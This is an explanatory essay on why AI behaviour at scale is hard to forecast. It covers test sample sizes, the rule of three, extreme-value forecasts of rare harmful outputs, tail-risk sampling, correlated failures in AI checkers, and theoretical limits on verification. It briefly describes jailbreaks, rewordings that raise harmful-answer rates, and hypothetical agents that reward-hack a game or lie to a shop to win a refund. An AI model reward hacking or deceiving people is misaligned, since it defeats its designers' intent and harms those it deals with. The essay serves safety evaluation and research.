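# Why AI behaviour at scale is hard to forecast, and how to make policy without a forecast

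## What scale and deep uncertainty mean here

AI developers usually test a new system on hundreds or thousands of cases and then release it into services that answer billions of requests a day. Forecasting behaviour at scale means trying to predict from those tests what the released system will do. This matters for policy because companies and governments have to make decisions about a release before users have made most of those requests.

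An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or conduct, usually before release. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public or by staff at the company that built it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions a day that language models (AI models that work in text) receive after deployment. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest. At that rate, ChatGPT received a thousand messages, the size of one such test, about every thirtieth of a second.

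The services have grown since. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported in October that other companies' software now sends Google's models nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute, up 40% in three months. At that rate, traffic would almost double in six months.

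### Three kinds of scale

Model scale is the size of a model and the computing power used to train it. Surprises come when a larger model can do something that its predecessor could not. Suppose a shop runs its customer-service chatbot on a small model that manages only English, and has checked the chatbot's refund rules in English. The shop moves to a larger model. A customer then writes in Welsh, and the chatbot replies in fluent Welsh, although nobody has tested the refund rules in that language. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that prompts in a language uncommon in a model's training data can sometimes get past its safeguards. In the report, "emergent capabilities" are abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Emergent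 behaviour is a wider term for anything a larger model or a larger group does that was absent, or not visible, in smaller ones.

Use scale is the number of times a deployed system is used. Increasing it can bring surprises even if the model doesn't change. For example, a chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller once in every ten million messages. That is its failure rate, the share of uses in which a specified unwanted behaviour occurs. A test of a thousand messages would almost certainly miss the problem, but at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume the chatbot would recommend a dangerous dose about 250 times a day.

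An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps and does more than answer questions. Agent scale is the number of agents running at once that can affect one another. Suppose ten thousand people each tell an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as the price falls below £80. One such agent would be convenient for its owner, but ten thousand watching the same page could crash the ticket site, or buy all the cheap seats in a second and push the price back up, even though each agent did exactly what its owner asked.

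A new product can combine a bigger model, more users and more agents, which may make it hard to tell which of the three caused a surprise.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues trace it to three weaknesses in testing. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't measure the ability they are meant to. A model can, for instance, use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Second, good scores are a poor guide to performance in practice. In a medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, people use general-purpose systems in so many ways that testers cannot anticipate every failure.

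A large part of the gap comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers tested a system on and those it receives in use. A medical benchmark may consist of tidy exam questions, while a frightened parent leaves out the child's weight and misspells the drug. The shift also continues after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* sampled accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that, six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A test set that matched what new users ask would therefore fit the same people less well six months later. Jones and colleagues write that data from beta tests, small trial releases before the main one, can partly correct for distribution shift but not for changes over time.

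Jones and colleagues distinguish the problem of distribution shift from that of sheer numbers. They write *m* for the number of queries in the evaluation and *n* for the number in deployment. *n* is often several orders of magnitude larger than *m*, so even if both sets come from the same distribution, at least one failure is more likely in deployment. In that case, the model's failure rate is the same after release, but the testers did not draw enough cases to see a failure. A developer who makes the test questions more realistic reduces the distribution shift but still has far fewer test cases than real ones. Running ten times as many exam questions increases the number of test cases but shows nothing more about how the model responds to frightened parents.

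### Rare, unlooked-for, or not there yet

People who say that a behaviour "appears only at scale" may mean that it is rare, that nobody thought to look for it, or that it does not exist until many systems or people interact. Each claim needs its own evidence.

When testing misses a behaviour because it is rare, the model already had the behaviour and the sample was too small to show it. Testers can take more samples of the same kind and use statistics, which can at least turn a clean test into an upper limit on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour when the model answers it once. They estimate this from repeated answers to the same query, and for many queries it is below one in a hundred but above zero, even where the model refuses nearly every time. Testers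 can then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the AI company's own summary of the work, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold the deep water is. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, since a lake can have a cold layer that cannot be predicted from shallow readings.

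A larger sample does not help to find a behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Jones and colleagues use a function called *B*, which marks each output with a one if it shows the behaviour in question, such as working instructions for making chlorine gas, and with a zero if it does not. Somebody has to specify *B*, and a behaviour for which nobody has done so can be common and still not appear in the results. Bengio and colleagues report an example in which researchers fine-tuned language models (gave them further training) to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A test of ordinary length would have found an effect that large if it had included the right questions.

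It helps to have people with different ideas about what might go wrong search more widely for problems, and to watch for those that turn up in use. Developers already hire red teams, groups who attack a system to find its faults, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that systems must be monitored after release as well as tested before it, and cites a precedent from medicine. A US Food and Drug Administration incident database held reports of medical devices that failed in race-related ways. Those reports informed new health department guidelines on whom pre-clinical trials of such devices should represent, so later trials could check for a fault that earlier ones had not been built to catch.

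The ticket-buying agents illustrate the remaining claim, that the behaviour does not exist until many systems or people interact. Somebody could run one of those agents alone ten billion times and never see the ticket site crash. An elicitation probability, even a very small one, cannot describe the crash, because it is defined for one query to one model. The group need not be large or consist only of machines. A single long conversation between a person and an AI system is enough, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that static benchmarks cannot capture harms that emerge through such sustained exchanges. Evidence about interaction has to come from the interacting group, through experiments with many agents, trials in which people use the system for weeks, and monitoring of the real population. This evidence is expensive to collect, and results from fifty agents in a laboratory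 may be a poor guide to how fifty thousand behave outside it.

One behaviour can fall under more than one of these claims, or move from one to another. For example, a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may work once in a million attempts. If somebody posts a successful one online and thousands of people copy it, its past frequency is no longer much use for predicting its future frequency. The misuse forecasts of Jones and colleagues cover only attackers who do not adapt, which is a reasonable starting point but excludes this case.

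### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual terms for what forecasters can and cannot quantify go back to the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where experience or calculation gives the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances. In an older example he retells, a nearly constant share of champagne bottles burst, so makers can treat the breakage as a fixed cost and pass it on to buyers without knowing which bottles will burst. Fire insurance similarly turns possible losses into a fixed cost for owners who each have only one building. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too close to unique to be grouped this way, such as a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and even how good the estimate is, but has no table of sufficiently similar decisions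 to check it against.

Knight did not think the line was sharp. He wrote that nothing is wholly unique, and that anyone can form a class by being loose enough about what counts as similar. In AI, a known fault in a chatbot with months of usage logs is close to the champagne bottles. The release of a much larger model to a billion people is closer to the factory, because people dispute whether the new model resembles earlier ones closely enough to be classed with them.

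People often attach probabilities to unique events and act on them. Knight agreed, and wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. The distinction mattered to him because decision-makers can turn a risk into a predictable cost by grouping cases, but have no dependable way to do that with an uncertainty. Near the end of a list of the ways people meet uncertainty, he also added, almost as an afterthought, events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it is hardly right to call them errors of judgement. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which applies Knight to the most advanced AI, gives these events much more weight. It interprets Knight's uncertainty as the case where people can list the possible events and lack only the probabilities. For advanced AI it adds "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists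 John Kay and Mervyn King, in which people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter, which is the problem of the missing *B* on a larger scale.

Deep uncertainty is a later idea, from policy analysts working on long-range problems such as climate change. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, use the term for uncertainties that probabilities cannot handle, among them doubt about the structure of the model itself and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They quote an earlier analyst, Edward Quade, for whom uncertainties of the dice-throwing sort were "among the least of our worries". In the version of RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

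- the conceptual models that describe how the main forces in a system relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables;
- how to weigh and value the outcomes.

For AI, the item on conceptual models covers disputes about whether good conduct in a small model carries over to a large one. The item on probability distributions covers the chance that a given release contributes to a disaster. The item on value covers how much everyday benefit to a billion users should count against a small chance of a very large harm, a question that no amount of test data will settle.

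Knight describes a single manufacturer making an estimate. RAND's definition also covers disagreement among people who have to decide together, so uncertainty can be deep even when every expert is confident. This makes the term easy to overuse, because people disagree about almost anything. It is best to apply it to particular questions rather than to AI as a whole. The painkiller chatbot's failure rate, for example, is an ordinary risk because its owner can measure it from logs. When the uncertainty is deep, analysts look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures rather than best in a single predicted one.

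### Totals and particular acts

Predicting a total or an average is often much easier than predicting a particular act. Knight observed that producers can foresee what many customers together will want more accurately than individual customers can foresee their own wants. Chatbot companies are in a similar position to those producers. By UNU's count, about one ChatGPT message in ten involves tutoring, and OpenAI can plan around that share without knowing what a particular user will type next. Similarly, a company could expect its chatbot to give about 250 dangerous answers about painkillers tomorrow without being able to tell who will get them.

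For many harms, a company only needs to know the total. It can then set money aside, or decide that 250 is too many and hold the product back. The total is a poor guide where one event could be a catastrophe, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries. The average probability can be very near zero even if one query elicits the behaviour almost every time.

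Totals are also less steady when the cases behind them are less independent. Champagne bottles burst more or less independently, so the breakages even out. If every bottle came from one bad batch of glass, the year's loss would be either trivial or ruinous, and last year's average would be little help in predicting which. AI systems are closer to the bad batch, because a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Interaction also makes totals less steady, because what ten thousand agents do together is no longer the sum of what each would do alone. Some prediction is still possible. The operator of the ticket site cannot know which agents will get the seats, but can be fairly sure of a rush in the second after the price drops.

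## Statistical theory: what a clean test proves about a billion uses

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 test messages and gets no dangerous answers. The failure rate could still be above zero, but the result limits how high it could plausibly be. This limit is easy to calculate and looser than a perfect score might suggest.

### The rule of three

Call the failure rate *r* and the number of tests *m*. If the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, each has a chance of 1 − *r* of passing, and the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *r*)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

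(1 − *r*)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *m* log(1 − *r*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, log(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so *mr* is about 3 and

*r* ≈ 3/*m*

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests, more than the number of messages ChatGPT received in a day in mid-2025.

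By the same reasoning, *m* tests have a 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ chance of catching a failure of known frequency *r*. The chatbot that recommends a dangerous painkiller dose once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of doing so in a million tests, but would do so about 100 times in a billion uses. Testers would need 30 million messages for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the probability that a system will keep running without failure, which a 95% bound does not give. They start from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and update it on the test. If the observer starts out knowing nothing, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a chance of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. After 1,000 clean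 hours, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. If we count uses instead of hours, a chatbot with 10,000 clean tests has about one chance in 100,000 of getting through the next billion uses without a failure.

An observer can start with more confidence than that, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

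### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers who write software for aircraft ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years.

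Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. The faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record from before the fix no longer fully counts as evidence. This problem may be worse for AI developers who retrain a model after a failed test, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault they meant to fix.

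Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

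Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft or cars because testers don't have to wait for inputs to arrive. Butler and Finelli found that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets their requirement, if testers could feed it ten inputs a second. But somebody also has to check the answers, which they warn often takes longer than producing them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, partly disagrees with the pessimists and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For AI, whether testing can show enough reliability depends on the target failure rate. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 messages takes 300,000 clean tests, which is feasible for a large company. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes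 3 billion, which is much harder.

A company might instead argue that its earlier models all turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good releases out of eight would give 90%, leaving one chance in ten that the ninth falls short. Even this holds only if the ninth model is the same sort of thing as the other eight.

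### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The rule of three treats all passed tests alike, although some queries come much closer to failure than others. The extrapolation from elicitation probabilities by Jones and colleagues makes use of these differences. Their main method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test queries. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the model's own word probabilities give *p* directly, and nobody has to wait for the model to produce the sentence.
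2. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Higher probabilities get higher scores, and the double logarithm squeezes even a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ onto a short scale, where it scores about −4.5.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability *S* of each, meaning the share of all queries of this kind that would score higher. The top score in 1,000 queries gets about one in 1,000, the next gets two in 1,000, and so on.
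4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through the ten points. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment, and turn that score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. They assume the Gumbel type, for which log *S* falls in a nearly straight line once the scores are high enough. They give some reasons to expect this type for language models, but the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

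The forecast itself takes two lines of algebra. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S* = 1/*n*:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* where the equation here has log *n* + *b*. Their minus sign must be a slip, since it does not follow from their previous line, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

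In an invented example with only two points, to keep the arithmetic simple, the top score is −2.0 in 100 queries and −1.7 in 1,000. If the score keeps rising by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches −1.1 at 100,000. The formula gives the same answer, with *a* about −7.68 and *b* about −19.96. Anyone who copied the printed sign would get a score of 4.1 and forecast a 98% chance of eliciting the behaviour, rather than 5%.

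| Number of queries | Top score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | −1.7 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | −1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.40 |

Somebody repeating the worst query in the test of 1,000 would succeed about once in 240 tries. With the worst of 100,000 queries, they would succeed once in 20. The last row extrapolates further and is much less reliable, because it assumes a million times as many queries as the larger test.

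### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They then divided the queries into small test sets and larger sets that stood in for deployment. When they forecast the worst query, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the larger sets had 10,000 to 90,000.

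They compared their method with a simpler one, called log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to predict the highest score. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
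| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method does worse because it relies on the bulk of ordinary queries, which may be a poor guide to the few with the highest scores. It also errs more often in the dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for the method that uses only the top ten scores.

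The method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and mistaking 10⁻³⁰ for 10⁻²⁶ would make no difference to a release decision. Measured as plain differences between probabilities, the average errors were all below 0.02.

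In a smaller experiment that came closer to the decision a developer has to make, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from a model and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. They looked at cases where no test query produced such an answer more than half the time but some deployment query did. The forecast gave warning in 75% of these cases, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning in the other 25%.

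Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend to billions of queries, since the line on their chart would only need to be a little longer. Someone still has to show that the line stays straight over that range.

### When the line bends

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) reports that the method has a built-in bias that typically makes it over-predict failures, which is the safer kind of error. But if the test misses a rare kind of input that often causes failures, this offsets the bias and the forecast can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum set out the same analysis at length.

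The method tends to over-predict because of how it places its points. It assumes that about one query in 101 would reach the top score from 100 queries. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the top score is usually rarer than that, so the method overestimates how common high scores are.

Depending on the model, the straight line can also make the forecast too high, if scores level off among the rarest queries, or too low, if they climb faster there. The forecast can also fail badly when the dangerous queries are of a different kind from the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes the model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of this type, while ten billion real ones would include about a hundred. Drawing the line better would not help if the common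 prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

To see what happens with real users, Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models of very different sizes, using 44 test prompts at a time. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate for each model, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Bigger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

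Forty-four prompts is a very small test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried five measures with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, and the average forecast was too high on four of them. On one of those four, a similar offensive-word measure, the forecast was too low again when the test had only 1,000 prompts. A developer therefore cannot count on over-prediction as a safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting method, fine-tuning it so that its riskiest responses fall closer to the line. In a game where users try to trick a model into revealing a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts also improved the forecasts, but it ruined the models, which then answered most ordinary questions with rows of asterisks. A gentler version kept the models working and cut the error by a factor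 of about three. The password game deliberately included rare attacks, and the model had been trained on attacks of the same kinds, so it is still unclear whether the fine-tuning would help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Rare answers to a single query

Measuring *p* for whole answers can require asking the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single try can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples for each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

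Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples a test needs. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 20,000 tries, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have.

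A tester who has a less safe version of a model can also blend it with the original in different proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. That saving was for distinguishing requests the model occasionally answers from those it never answered in 100,000 tries, which is easier than accurately estimating the rate for each request. The method also relies on another straight-line trend, which may not hold for other models.

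These methods reduce the work needed to measure the queries a tester already has, but they do not add the kinds of query whose absence makes forecasts too low.

### Failures that come together

Even the rule of three, which needs no curve-fitting, assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts by writing 100 templates and varying each one slightly, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent prompts. The rule's upper bound for 100 clean tests is 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

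Independence matters again if a developer relies on one system to catch another's mistakes. Aircraft engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

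Copies of a single AI model are even less likely to fail independently, because they are the same program with the same flaws. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 uses, and a second copy that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the misses were independent, about 1,000 dangerous answers would get through in a billion uses. If the checker instead shares the chatbot's flaws and misses every dangerous answer, a million get through. A short trial may not reveal the difference. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year's testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would rate the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

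Shared flaws can also make many failures happen at around the same time. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong advice about a blood-pressure pill that hardly anyone mentions. The flaw does little harm until a newspaper reports that the pill has been recalled, and then thousands of people ask about it on the same afternoon. The average failure rate over the year could still be very low. Agents that react to one another can add further failures.

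### Different inputs and unnamed failures

A clean test is also weak evidence about inputs unlike those tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A language model's reliability can change with the wording of a request alone. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

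Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from 30% of these reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. This is encouraging, but they split the requests at random, so most requests in the second group probably had a close match in the first. Predicting the worst case for requests on a new subject would be a harder test.

A forecast of the worst case can be wrong even when the test inputs resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. Their proof adds a dangerous kind of query that makes up a fraction 2/*n* of inputs, where *n* is the number of uses. In a billion uses, about two queries would be of this kind, and they would hardly affect any average but could determine the worst case.

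Developers can allow for some differences between the test and actual use. If they could be sure that risky queries are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, they could forecast for ten times as many queries as they expect. They can also replay real conversations through a new model before release, which brings the test inputs closer to those in actual use. Neither precaution protects much against attackers who adapt to the finished model.

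The rule of three covers only failures that the tester has defined and can recognise. If the person or program that grades the answers catches only half of the dangerous ones, the bound after a clean test doubles to 6/*m*. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence for each substance, and they acknowledge that this misses the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order.

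Butler and Finelli describe software as either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose chatbot, so testers have to bound its failures one kind at a time.

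## Theoretical limits on predicting complex and capable systems

A tester who had an AI system's whole program and a complete specification to check it against might hope to prove that the system never fails, instead of estimating how often it does. A mathematician proved in 1953 that no method can do this for every program. Sceptics about AI forecasting also argue that nobody can predict a system cleverer than themselves, that a large group of interacting parts doesn't behave like its parts, and that people change what they do in response to a system or a forecast. All of these arguments are partly right, but they rule out less than they seem to.

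### Programs that no checker can judge

Under Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which are those that every program has or that none has.

The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would leak a password. To find out whether a given program ever stops, someone could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and leaks the password if the first finishes. The second program would leak the password exactly when the first stops, so the checker would solve Turing's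 problem. Therefore, no such checker can exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. An AI system is a program, and always giving acceptable outputs is a non-trivial property of its behaviour, so no single procedure can decide for every AI system whether it has that property. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the result to agents that interact with their surroundings.

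For a simple prohibition, proving compliance can be harder than proving a violation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide whether each one may run. If a program opens a safe it should leave shut, the gatekeeper can prove this by running it up to that step. But no finite amount of watching proves that a program will never open the safe. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe only if it finds one. Proving that program safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

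However, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, Rice's theorem only rules out a method that decides the question for every program. It can still be decided for particular programs. For example, a two-line program that loads a number and returns it will not open a safe. Melo and colleagues add that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and always stops, so a tester could in principle check every input. This is infeasible in practice, because even a prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Running the model in a loop, as agents do, can also remove the guarantee that it stops, though a limit on the number of steps restores it.

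A time limit makes any program checkable, but checking may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, do almost as much computation as running them for the full time allowed. To illustrate this, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to run the checker on their own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The one checker that simulated the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

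Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest, but watching for 128 steps missed none of any length. These figures exclude programs whose safety Pérez-Acle could not establish. The programs had at most 24 instructions, so we can infer little from them about how often a real agent would cause trouble. The results do suggest that the hardest programs to check are those someone has designed to defeat the checker.

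The theorem also doesn't rule out estimating average rates. To estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, a tester only needs answers that finish and someone to judge them. The rule of three works just as well for a program that nobody can prove safe.

### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, explains the problem using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as good at chess as it was. Its programmers were not that good, so they could not predict all its moves.

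Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

The proof only rules out predicting every decision. A club player might predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose because of the tenth. The proof also assumes that the predictor has no help. A tester with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move in a given position by running the copy, which is roughly what an evaluation does. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

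It is often easier to predict where a capable system will end up than how it will get there. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can be confident of arriving even though you can't predict the turns, because you know your friend wants to get you there and can drive. Similarly, a reader commenting on the essay points out that you can predict a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on.

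Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that this is real knowledge. Suppose you give a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than you realised, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

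How much this helps with AI depends on whether anyone knows the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards, and it may learn to pursue a goal they did not intend. Melo and colleagues describe an agent whose designers want it to finish a game but reward it for points. The agent may find that exploiting a quirk in the game earns more points than finishing. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Someone who assumed the agent's goal was to finish the game would predict the wrong outcome.

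Knowing an agent's goal also does little to help you predict the harm it will do on the way. Your friend could get you to the airport by driving through red lights. You might be confident that a capable agent will get its owner a refund from a shop, but not know whether it will lie about the product being broken. Yampolskiy argues that most ways to reach a desirable state are themselves unsafe or have bad side effects. Deep Blue therefore makes prediction look easier than it usually is, because in chess only the result matters and the rules prevent harmful ways of winning. For most AI products, a company has to care about how the system acts as well as the outcome.

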